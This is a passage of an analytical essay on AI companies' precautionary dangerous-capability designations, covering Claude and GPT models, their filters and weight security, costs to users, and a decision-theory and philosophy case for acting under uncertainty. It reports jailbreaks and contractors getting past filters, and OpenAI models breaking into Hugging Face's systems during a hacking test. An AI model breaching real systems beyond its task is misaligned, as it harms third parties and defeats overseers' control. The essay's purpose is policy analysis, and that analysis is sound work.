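OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, its benchmark for a large effect. The p-values, which give the chance of a result at least this strong if the true effect were exactly 0.6, were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. OpenAI took these non-significant results to mean that the Agent had no large effect. That inference roughly holds here because a one-sided test with a fixed margin can be reversed, although non-significant results usually don't justify it. Testing whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect, clearly for anthrax and only just for abrin, but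 they do not rule out a moderate one.

Even a much bigger trial of this design could not have settled the designation, because High describes the model without its safeguards. OpenAI ran the trial to test those safeguards, using a pre-release version of the product. In the parallel testing by experts, such a version came with refusal training and early filters. If the novices learned little, the model may have had little to teach them, or the protections may have worked.

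OpenAI does not appear to have later published a conclusion on whether ChatGPT Agent met the threshold. The closest evidence is a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which gave novices unfiltered models from the same summer but was too small to answer the question.

### Claude Mythos 5, June 2026

A year later, Anthropic handled doubt in two ways in one document. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version with extra safeguards, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5.

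Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold for known weapons, and it treated Mythos 5 as having the capability. The automated tests gave mixed results. The model scored 0.56 on virology questions where experts score 0.22. It scored 0.91 and 0.77 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Two earlier models had scored higher on the second task, and Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewarded. Mythos 5 succeeded for 2 of 10 pathogens on a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, which fell short of Anthropic's lower level of concern.

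Those numbers hardly affected the classification, because Anthropic would have classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", given the model's general strength and the status of the models before it. A low test score can no longer clear a model on its own. Anthropic was still applying the 2025 burden of proof in practice after removing it from the policy.

The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons and a much stronger adversary. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists throughout the process, from design to deployment. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not reach it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

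The strongest sign of possible danger came from an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled in using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

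Anthropic took the generalists' first and second places to suggest that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", but six teams are too few to show that. If specialists had no advantage, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. A modest specialist advantage would make that result less common, but not rare. The exercise also can't show that the specialists would have won without the model, because every team used it.

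On a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5 also did about as well as the best of 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology. On a second task, predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble, it did better than every other model tested, and misleading data affected it less. Several expert testers said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

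However, testers found that the model rarely produced an idea they considered new. It favoured over-complicated designs and went ahead with plans despite having detected flaws in them. In a trial where five teams of three used it to construct catastrophic scenarios, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic added that, in its wider experience, AI tends to do less well in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting its best scientific performance still takes a lot of expertise, both in the science and in using the models.

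The expertise point carries less weight for CB-2 than for CB-1, because a well-resourced team could hire people who know how to get the most from a model. Anthropic also listed among the limitations that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. This is not evidence for its verdict, because it is as compatible with a dangerous model as with a harmless one.

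The testing with people was also limited in some respects. In a trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists had access to the model and only three worked without it. Most of the testing with people used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that lacked refusal training. Anthropic expected this version to be about as capable as the final one but did not compare the two directly.

Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2 but "near the border". Its 2025 rule, which required a model to be sufficiently far below a threshold, would not have allowed this. Anthropic had since dropped that rule, so it could use its best judgement of which side the model was on. Its in-house experts wrote up the findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

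Anthropic still thought that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it restricted advanced biology in Fable 5. It added this protection in 2026 without making a designation, which it had needed in 2025 to justify stronger protection.

Anthropic's assessment also changed more than its verdicts show. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift with novel weapons. In June, it believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift" them. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, because the June definition requires the model to substitute for a scarce expert, and speeding up a team that already has one is not enough. It rated the resulting risk as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

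### The CB-2 verdict from August to November

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic listed an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since its February report. The August report came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The June system card had already defined the novel weapons threshold, CB-2, in terms of scarce expertise, so the change may well predate the June verdict. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic again did not go as far as saying that its models can replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. It still rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty.

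Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next two versions. According to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 would not let a well-resourced team do without such experts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that in November Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold.

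The threshold changed at some point after February, so the judgement on Opus 4.6 may not be comparable with the later verdicts. The June and August descriptions of the threshold do match on scarce expertise. The fixed baseline of 2023 models also helps keep verdicts comparable. Without it, a model could stay below the threshold just because its predecessors already offered most of the same help.

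### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

The Astra case began with less published evidence than any of the others. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and the views of experts, but gave no scores. It had rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or, given only a general goal, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

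On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. It had three new pieces of evidence. The first was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI did not rely on this score because Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built its own version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

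The third piece of evidence came closest to what the threshold describes. Experts set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had now observed the ability directly instead of inferring it from a proxy.

The published evidence still falls somewhat short of the threshold's wording. The framework requires success against "many" critical systems, at all levels of severity and without human intervention. OpenAI's examples come from browser software and one operating system. Its September summary also describes attacks "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than no human intervention. OpenAI may well have had more evidence than it released. The released evidence establishes beyond reasonable doubt that Astra can find and exploit serious unknown flaws, but the claim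 that it can do so in "many" critical systems rests on the company's judgement. Neither announcement identifies who made the decision, though under the framework the Safety Advisory Group reviews such findings.

### Other designations

These four cases are the best documented, but companies have made similar decisions about other models. Google DeepMind found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's early alert threshold for help with weapons. By OpenAI's later account, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. The company again said that it lacked definitive evidence. xAI's framework differs from the others because it limits how often a model may answer dangerous requests, regardless of what the model is capable of.

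| Company and model | Date | Area | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | Early alert reached, safeguards added as a precaution |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Filters added, no capability designation |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cybersecurity | Treated as High as a precaution |
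| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 for known weapons, judged unable to help with novel ones |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 2026 | Cybersecurity | Assessed as High, not Critical |

### Why only the cyber question closed

OpenAI settled the Astra question in 25 days, but there is still no public answer for Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent more than a year after their release. OpenAI was not obviously more diligent in one case than in the others. A tester can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine, see at once whether the attack works, and report the flaw to the software's maintainers. The isolation lets the tester try the dangerous act itself without causing harm. Nobody can do that with a pathogen, and the only large laboratory trial with safe materials was inconclusive.

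Cyber testing has an advantage mainly when an attack succeeds, because that proves the model has the capability. A failed attack may only reflect poor elicitation. If Astra had found nothing in August, OpenAI would have had trouble ruling out the Critical level, and the doubt could have lasted as long as it has for Opus 4. When companies have confidently ruled out a capability, the model has usually been well below the threshold, as Sonnet 4 was in 2025.

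Companies flagged Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Astra because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. Astra is the only one of the three whose status a company has since settled publicly, and it turned out to have the capability. But the available tests were far better at confirming the danger than at refuting it, so a correct designation was much more likely than a false alarm to be publicly resolved. Astra's case therefore does not show how many of the biological designations were false alarms.

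## What a designation switches on, what it costs and how it ends

A precautionary designation brings much the same safeguards as a confirmed one. These safeguards take up the company's computing power and engineering time, and sometimes cause delays. They also make the model less useful to some users, especially biologists and people who defend computer systems.

### What ASL-3 added for Opus 4

Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could often defeat that training with a jailbreak, a request worded to get around a model's restrictions. ASL-3 added Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and the main model's answers in real time. They block a narrow class of content, which at first covered only biological weapons.

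Anthropic designed the filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a field, rather than to block every dangerous fact. It assumed that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past an earlier version of the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The filters that protected Opus 4 were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. But on an automated test of known attacks, they blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a previous version.

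Anthropic also offered up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch black markets for such jailbreaks. Organisations that needed the blocked content for legitimate work could get an exemption after Anthropic checked their identity, security and record as customers.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls that protect the model's weights, including a requirement that two people approve any access to them. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a thief would have to copy them slowly, which gives the company time to notice.

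### What the Critical designation added for Astra

Because Critical safeguards apply during development, OpenAI's first measures affected its own staff. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused internal projects using Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every task in which Astra acted as an agent. Eleven days later, a significant number of the paused projects were still on hold.

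Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work.

It is hard to say how much delay the designation caused, because OpenAI gave both the evidence about Astra and a separate break-in as reasons for slowing down. During a hacking test, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later and then paused the training of new models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

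OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement, so the designation can't have delayed the release by much more than that, and may have delayed it by less. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI planned to delay the release, but the original date was never public.

### Which responses are cheap

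Neither company has published a full account of what its safeguards cost. Anthropic described the extra computing for its filters as "moderate" and gave no figure. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Much of that monitoring would have existed without the designation, because OpenAI now requires it for any training or evaluation that involves tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The designation extended the monitoring to all of Astra's other tool use inside the company. OpenAI later added similar monitoring for customers' tool use, at what it called "significant compute cost".

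Filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4 blocked either the question or the answer for 72.3% of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic reported as a sign of good coverage. But the test covers practical laboratory problems and leaves out some clearly hazardous material, so a virologist without an exemption might have found Opus 4 of little use in the laboratory.

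Making the filters stricter also makes them block more harmless questions. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained them on variations of known jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless advanced biology questions they blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with much broader filters, which blocked almost all biology queries, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A less capable model answers the blocked queries, so users lose whatever Fable 5's answer would have added. Anthropic says that waiting for better filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

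In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter and reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. The loss to users therefore fell by less than 85%, because the requests still blocked were probably among the most valuable.

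The burden on users also depends on the alternative. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Mowshowitz estimates that Fable 5's filters for biology, hacking and AI research fire on about 5% of a user's ordinary queries. He argues that getting the weaker model for those queries is better than getting it for all of them, which is what would happen if Anthropic did not release Fable 5. This is right for most users. A professional biologist gains little from the release but is no worse off than without it.

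There are no comparable figures for Astra. OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. This is itself a security risk, because a flaw that a defender would have found with Astra stays open to attackers who have other tools.

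| Response | What is known about the cost | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow biology filters (Opus 4) | "Moderate" extra computing, some harmless requests blocked | Anthropic, virologists without an exemption |
| Security for the weights (Opus 4) | No figure | Anthropic |
| Broad biology filters (Fable 5) | Almost all biology queries at launch, about 85% fewer from August | Biologists |
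| Monitoring of internal work (Astra) | About 20% of the computing monitored | OpenAI |
| Limits on advanced cyber functions (Astra) | No figure | Defenders |
| Later release | About four weeks at most for Astra, and weeks or months if Anthropic had held back Fable 5 | All users and the company |

A company can also respond by writing a report, which is less burdensome than anything in the table. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 required the company to write up the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own if the model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but found this increasingly hard to establish. The company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. The report took staff time but did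 not block any user requests.

Precaution also takes less work the second time, because the company has already built the safeguards. When Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, for instance, it already had filters and security controls for such models. But while a delay ends when the model is released, a filter that blocks legitimate research keeps doing so until the company narrows or removes it.

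### Eleven months with the filters off

A designation can also remain in force while its safeguards are not running. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its biological filters did not work on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first switched on ASL-3, until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors rate models' answers or talk to the models to produce training data. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

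The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged, so the usual reviews had nothing to find. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

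- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems;
- 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers;
- 62 had no such explanation.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

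This is fairly reassuring, but it assumes that Sonnet 5 missed few harmful conversations, since people read only 92 transcripts themselves. It also assumes that a short conversation can't help an attacker much. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that it was not confident about this, and Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that an attacker may be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve.

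The gap also undermines part of Anthropic's original case for its safeguards. In 2025 the company expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It expected periods without working filters, which it considered worse than a day with such a jailbreak, to be rare. For the contractors, the filters were off every day for eleven months. Anthropic had also promised to test its safeguards for consistency across its products, but nobody checked the human feedback platforms, probably because its first Risk Report, in February, had not considered them as a source of risk.

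Anthropic changed its February rating in response. It had put the risk from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low" and now says that it should have been "low". It also thinks that other gaps of this kind, which it has not found, are more likely than it had believed. (In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but for a different reason. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, traces that change mainly to incidents in hacking tests.)

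The contractor platforms had a second failure in 2026. A few contractors used a software flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview without biological filters, which was then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

In other cases, a company switches the safeguards off on purpose to test what a model can do at full strength. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking ability, but Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during such a test, when the protections that customers get were off. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those protections would have prevented the break-in. If so, Sol's rating was correct, and the harm occurred because the safeguards were off.

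### How a designation ends

Astra's precautionary status ended when OpenAI confirmed that the model met the threshold, but its safeguards stayed in place. Something similar may have happened with Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Anthropic only "treated" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but wrote of the later Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". If the change of wording was deliberate, it amounts to a confirmation. It would still be little evidence about Opus 4, a much weaker model.

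A company can also find that the model is below the threshold, an option Anthropic kept open for Opus 4. When Anthropic narrowed the filter on Fable 5, it loosened a safeguard but left the model's CB-1 status unchanged, so it did not use this option.

A company can change the threshold instead. Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, on 26 May 2026, shortly before it published its verdict on Mythos 5. The old wording covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers, not only one that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic said the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern", and the new wording is more specific about what would make a novel weapon possible.

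But Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold, given how much help Anthropic thought the model could give well-resourced attackers without its safeguards. Anthropic had no CB-2 designation to lift at that point, but the revision probably prevented one.

The revision may have made little difference to users. Anthropic promises in its current policy that a model that reaches CB-2 will have protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, but it had already put wider biology filters on Fable 5. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, proposes warning levels between the thresholds to guide decisions like that one.

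Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite or otherwise get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 fits the second prediction and arguably the first. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax their rules, but wants them to have much stronger reasons when a release is pending.

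Finally, a company can retire the model. Once nobody can use it, its exact capabilities matter much less, though the company still has to protect the weights for as long as it keeps them. Retirement can also mean that those capabilities are never established. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in it. OpenAI has not publicly named the model, so outsiders may never learn which thresholds it had reached.

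No company appears to have publicly lowered a designation after finding that a model was below the threshold. If companies were checking, this would be good evidence that their designations were correct. If five designations each had an independent 50% chance of being a false alarm, all five would be correct only about 3% of the time, so thorough checks would almost certainly have led to at least one withdrawal.

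But, as with Opus 4, companies have little reason to check once the safeguards are in place. Most customers soon move on to a newer model that needs the same safeguards anyway, and a company that cleared a model wrongly would take the blame for any harm that followed. The lack of withdrawals is therefore weak evidence of how many designations were false alarms. A false alarm is also likely to last until the company retires the model, and the filters will block some users' legitimate work for that whole time.

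## When it is right to act before the evidence is in

A designation can be the right decision even if the model later turns out to be harmless, just as buying fire insurance isn't a mistake when the house doesn't burn down. Whether the decision was right depends on whether the precaution was worth its drawbacks, given what the company knew at the time. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a simple way to judge this.

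### How likely the danger has to be

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the model has the dangerous capability;
- *L*, the expected loss if it does and the company does nothing;
- *e*, the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent;
- *C*, the cost of the safeguards, including the cost to legitimate users.

A dangerous model does harm only if somebody uses it in a successful attack, so *L* is an average that already includes the chance of that happening. If a model with the capability had a 1% chance of leading to an attack that cost $10 trillion, *L* would be $100 billion.

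If the company does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. (This counts everyone's losses, not only the company's own.) If it adds the safeguards, it pays *C* whether or not the model is dangerous, and it still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, the part the safeguards don't prevent. Acting is better when *pL* is greater than *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + *C*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose *L* is $100 billion and *e* is one half. These numbers are invented, like all the dollar figures in the examples below. A filter that costs $20 million is worth adding if *p* is above 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. A long delay that costs $5 billion is worth it only if *p* is above 10%. If *p* is 2%, the company should add the filter and release the model on schedule.

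Being unable to rule out a risk can therefore justify filters long before it justifies a halt. The formula gives a different limit on *p* for each safeguard, so a company that uses one limit for all of them will either skip light safeguards or adopt burdensome ones too early. Anthropic departed from the single limit when it gave Fable 5 broad biology filters even though it judged the underlying model to be below CB-2.

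Safeguards also overlap. If the filter already prevents half the expected loss, the delay can reduce only the remaining $50 billion. If the delay halves that too, it prevents $25 billion and is worth its cost only when *p* is above 20%. A delay also only postpones the loss unless the time is used, for example, to improve the filters or let software makers fix flaws.

Safety frameworks rarely contain this kind of calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares them with aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which indicate whether harm is possible but often leave out external factors such as who the attackers are. Thresholds therefore concern *p* and provide little information about *L* or *e*. Commey points out in *Who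 Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that two equally capable models can warrant different release policies, for instance because attackers can find a substitute for one of them more easily.

### When a test result is worth waiting for

Instead of deciding now, a company can wait for more evidence. This makes sense only if the evidence could change what the company does.

Suppose *p* is 5% and the company is considering the $5 billion delay, leaving the filter aside. The expected loss is $5 billion if the company releases on schedule and $7.5 billion if it delays, so it should release. Now suppose a perfectly reliable test is available. If the model is dangerous, the company will delay and lose $55 billion, and if not, it will release and lose nothing. The expected loss falls to 5% of $55 billion, or $2.75 billion. The test is therefore worth $2.25 billion, and the company should wait for the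 result if waiting costs less than that.

Real tests are less reliable. A dangerous model might pass an easy test 98% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. If *p* starts at 5%, a pass raises it to about 8% and a failure lowers it to about 0.3%. But 8% is still too low to justify the delay, and 0.3% is still high enough to justify the filter. The company would add the filter and release on schedule whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it, even though the result is evidence about the model. A better test, which dangerous models pass 90% of the time and harmless ones 10%, would be worth about $1.55 billion, because a pass would raise *p* to 32%, which is high enough to justify the delay.

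This helps explain why Anthropic could leave the question about Opus 4 open. To justify removing a filter with few drawbacks, a test would have to lower *p* to a tiny fraction of a percent, and no available biology test can do that. Anthropic would have paid for the work, but most of the benefit would have gone to others, such as rivals with similar models or researchers who want to know how well the proxy tests work.

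While the company waits for the result, it should usually apply safeguards that impose little burden and are easy to remove. It can decide about the more burdensome ones when the result arrives. OpenAI roughly did this with Astra.

### Why weights are a special case

Waiting is worth more when a mistake can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) showed this for land use. They found that replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages, as cost-benefit analysis usually does, favours irreversible projects too much. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

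Fisher (1997) restates the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A landowner can permanently develop land now, or preserve it and choose again later, after learning more. Let *X* be the later value of the land if preserved and *Y* its later value if developed, both still unknown. An owner who keeps the choice open will take whichever turns out higher, and so expects E[max(*X*, *Y*)], the average of the higher value. An owner who must decide now can only get the higher of the two averages, max(E[*X*], E[*Y*]). The first quantity is never smaller than the second. The difference is the option value, also called quasi-option value, and it exists even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

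The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring benefits of $4 billion a year for two years, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause a loss of $100 billion. Publishing today is worth $8 billion minus $5 billion, or $3 billion, so it is better than never publishing. But suppose the company will know in a year whether the model is dangerous. If it waits, it gives up the first year's benefits and has a 95% chance of gaining the second year's $4 billion, which is worth $3.8 billion. Waiting is therefore better than publishing today by $0.8 billion.

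If the company instead runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model later. Suppose the benefits are the same, but a dangerous model would cause a tenth of the loss in the year before withdrawal. Offering the model immediately is then worth $7.3 billion, much more than waiting. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason not to publish weights while the risk is in doubt, but only a weak reason to hold back a model that the company can switch off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis before any release of weights, because release is permanent. It says that it is irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction, and it calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation if a model is only suspected of having that ability.

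The theft of a model's weights is just as permanent, because the company can't get them back. Filters can be added on the day the company discovers a danger. If the costs are similar, it should therefore secure the weights at a lower *p* than it requires for filters. Under ASL-3, Anthropic introduced weight security and filters at the same time.

The argument also depends on learning something in the meantime, because delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved (OECD, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*). This is a problem in biology, where the doubt about Opus 4 has lasted more than a year. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not the project went ahead. But AI companies learn partly by releasing a model, for example from the jailbreaks that users discover. A company can get some of that information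 from a small release to vetted users, which it can still reverse.

Caution can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government can't recover the money it spends on controls but can't undo the warming either. Similarly, nobody can reverse a biological attack or bring back patients who died because a drug arrived late. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the related point that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay can mean missing an opportunity altogether. A company can lift a filter within days, but a researcher may already have abandoned the project the filter blocked.

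### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The formula makes the evidence a company needs depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists should let the consequences of being wrong affect their conclusions.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. No amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain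 reaction. He did not know whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

The philosopher Heather Douglas has defended a similar view. In a 2009 passage that *Inductive Risk* quotes, she says scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". On this view, Anthropic was right to ask for stronger evidence before ruling out that Opus 4 could help with weapons than it would need for a claim about, say, the model's skill at translation. Values also affect earlier decisions, such as which test score counts as a sign of concern. If testers lower that score, they get more false alarms but miss fewer dangers.

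Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to give it to a child needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to give it to a pet monkey. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, its answer may be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory should report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use it.

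Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, and so must again judge whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. But he counted the objection among the most serious to his view, and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal.

Precautionary designations have the problem that Jeffrey described, because they give a single verdict to people with different decisions to make. OpenAI stated that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI itself had to choose its safeguards and release date, while governments had to consider whether to step in, and banks and hospitals had to decide how urgently to update their software. If OpenAI had published a probability, each of them could have applied their own standard for acting.

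Jeffrey has the better argument about what companies should publish. But a published probability would still involve value judgements. When a handful of experts estimate it from ambiguous results, 1% and 15% may both be defensible, and testers who worry most about missing a danger may lean towards the higher figure. A company would be more honest if it published a range with reasons instead of a single number. Somebody at the company still has to decide what to do with the model, and Rudner's point applies fully to that decision.

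According to Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the most common objection to Rudner's argument is that it confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting as if it were true. A precautionary designation avoids this confusion, because the company acts as though the model were dangerous without concluding that it is. Toxicologists do something similar when they estimate a safe dose for humans. They take a dose that was acceptable in animal experiments and usually divide it by 100, according to *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The factor of 100 is a default that they should replace when better information arrives, not a claim that humans are 100 times as sensitive. AI companies have adopted precautionary designations as a default too, but so far they have rarely replaced them.

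### The precautionary principle

In environmental policy, the precautionary principle supports acting before the evidence is complete. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version of the principle fits the formula, since *p* can be far below 100%. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy did.

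Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers the weak version sensible but almost trivial. He objects to a strong version, which calls for regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones, but it also prevents patients from getting drugs that would have saved their lives. Since both strict and lax testing create a risk, the principle forbids both. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

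The objection applies to AI safeguards. A filter on virology might delay a vaccine, and limits on Astra's cyber functions prevent defenders from fixing some flaws. A rule against anything that could possibly lead to a catastrophe would therefore forbid both releasing a model without a filter and using the filter.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is to restrict the principle to certain cases. Gardiner starts from a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is too timid. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first just to avoid getting 5 instead of 6. Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions:

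- the probabilities are unknown or very insecure;
- the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes;
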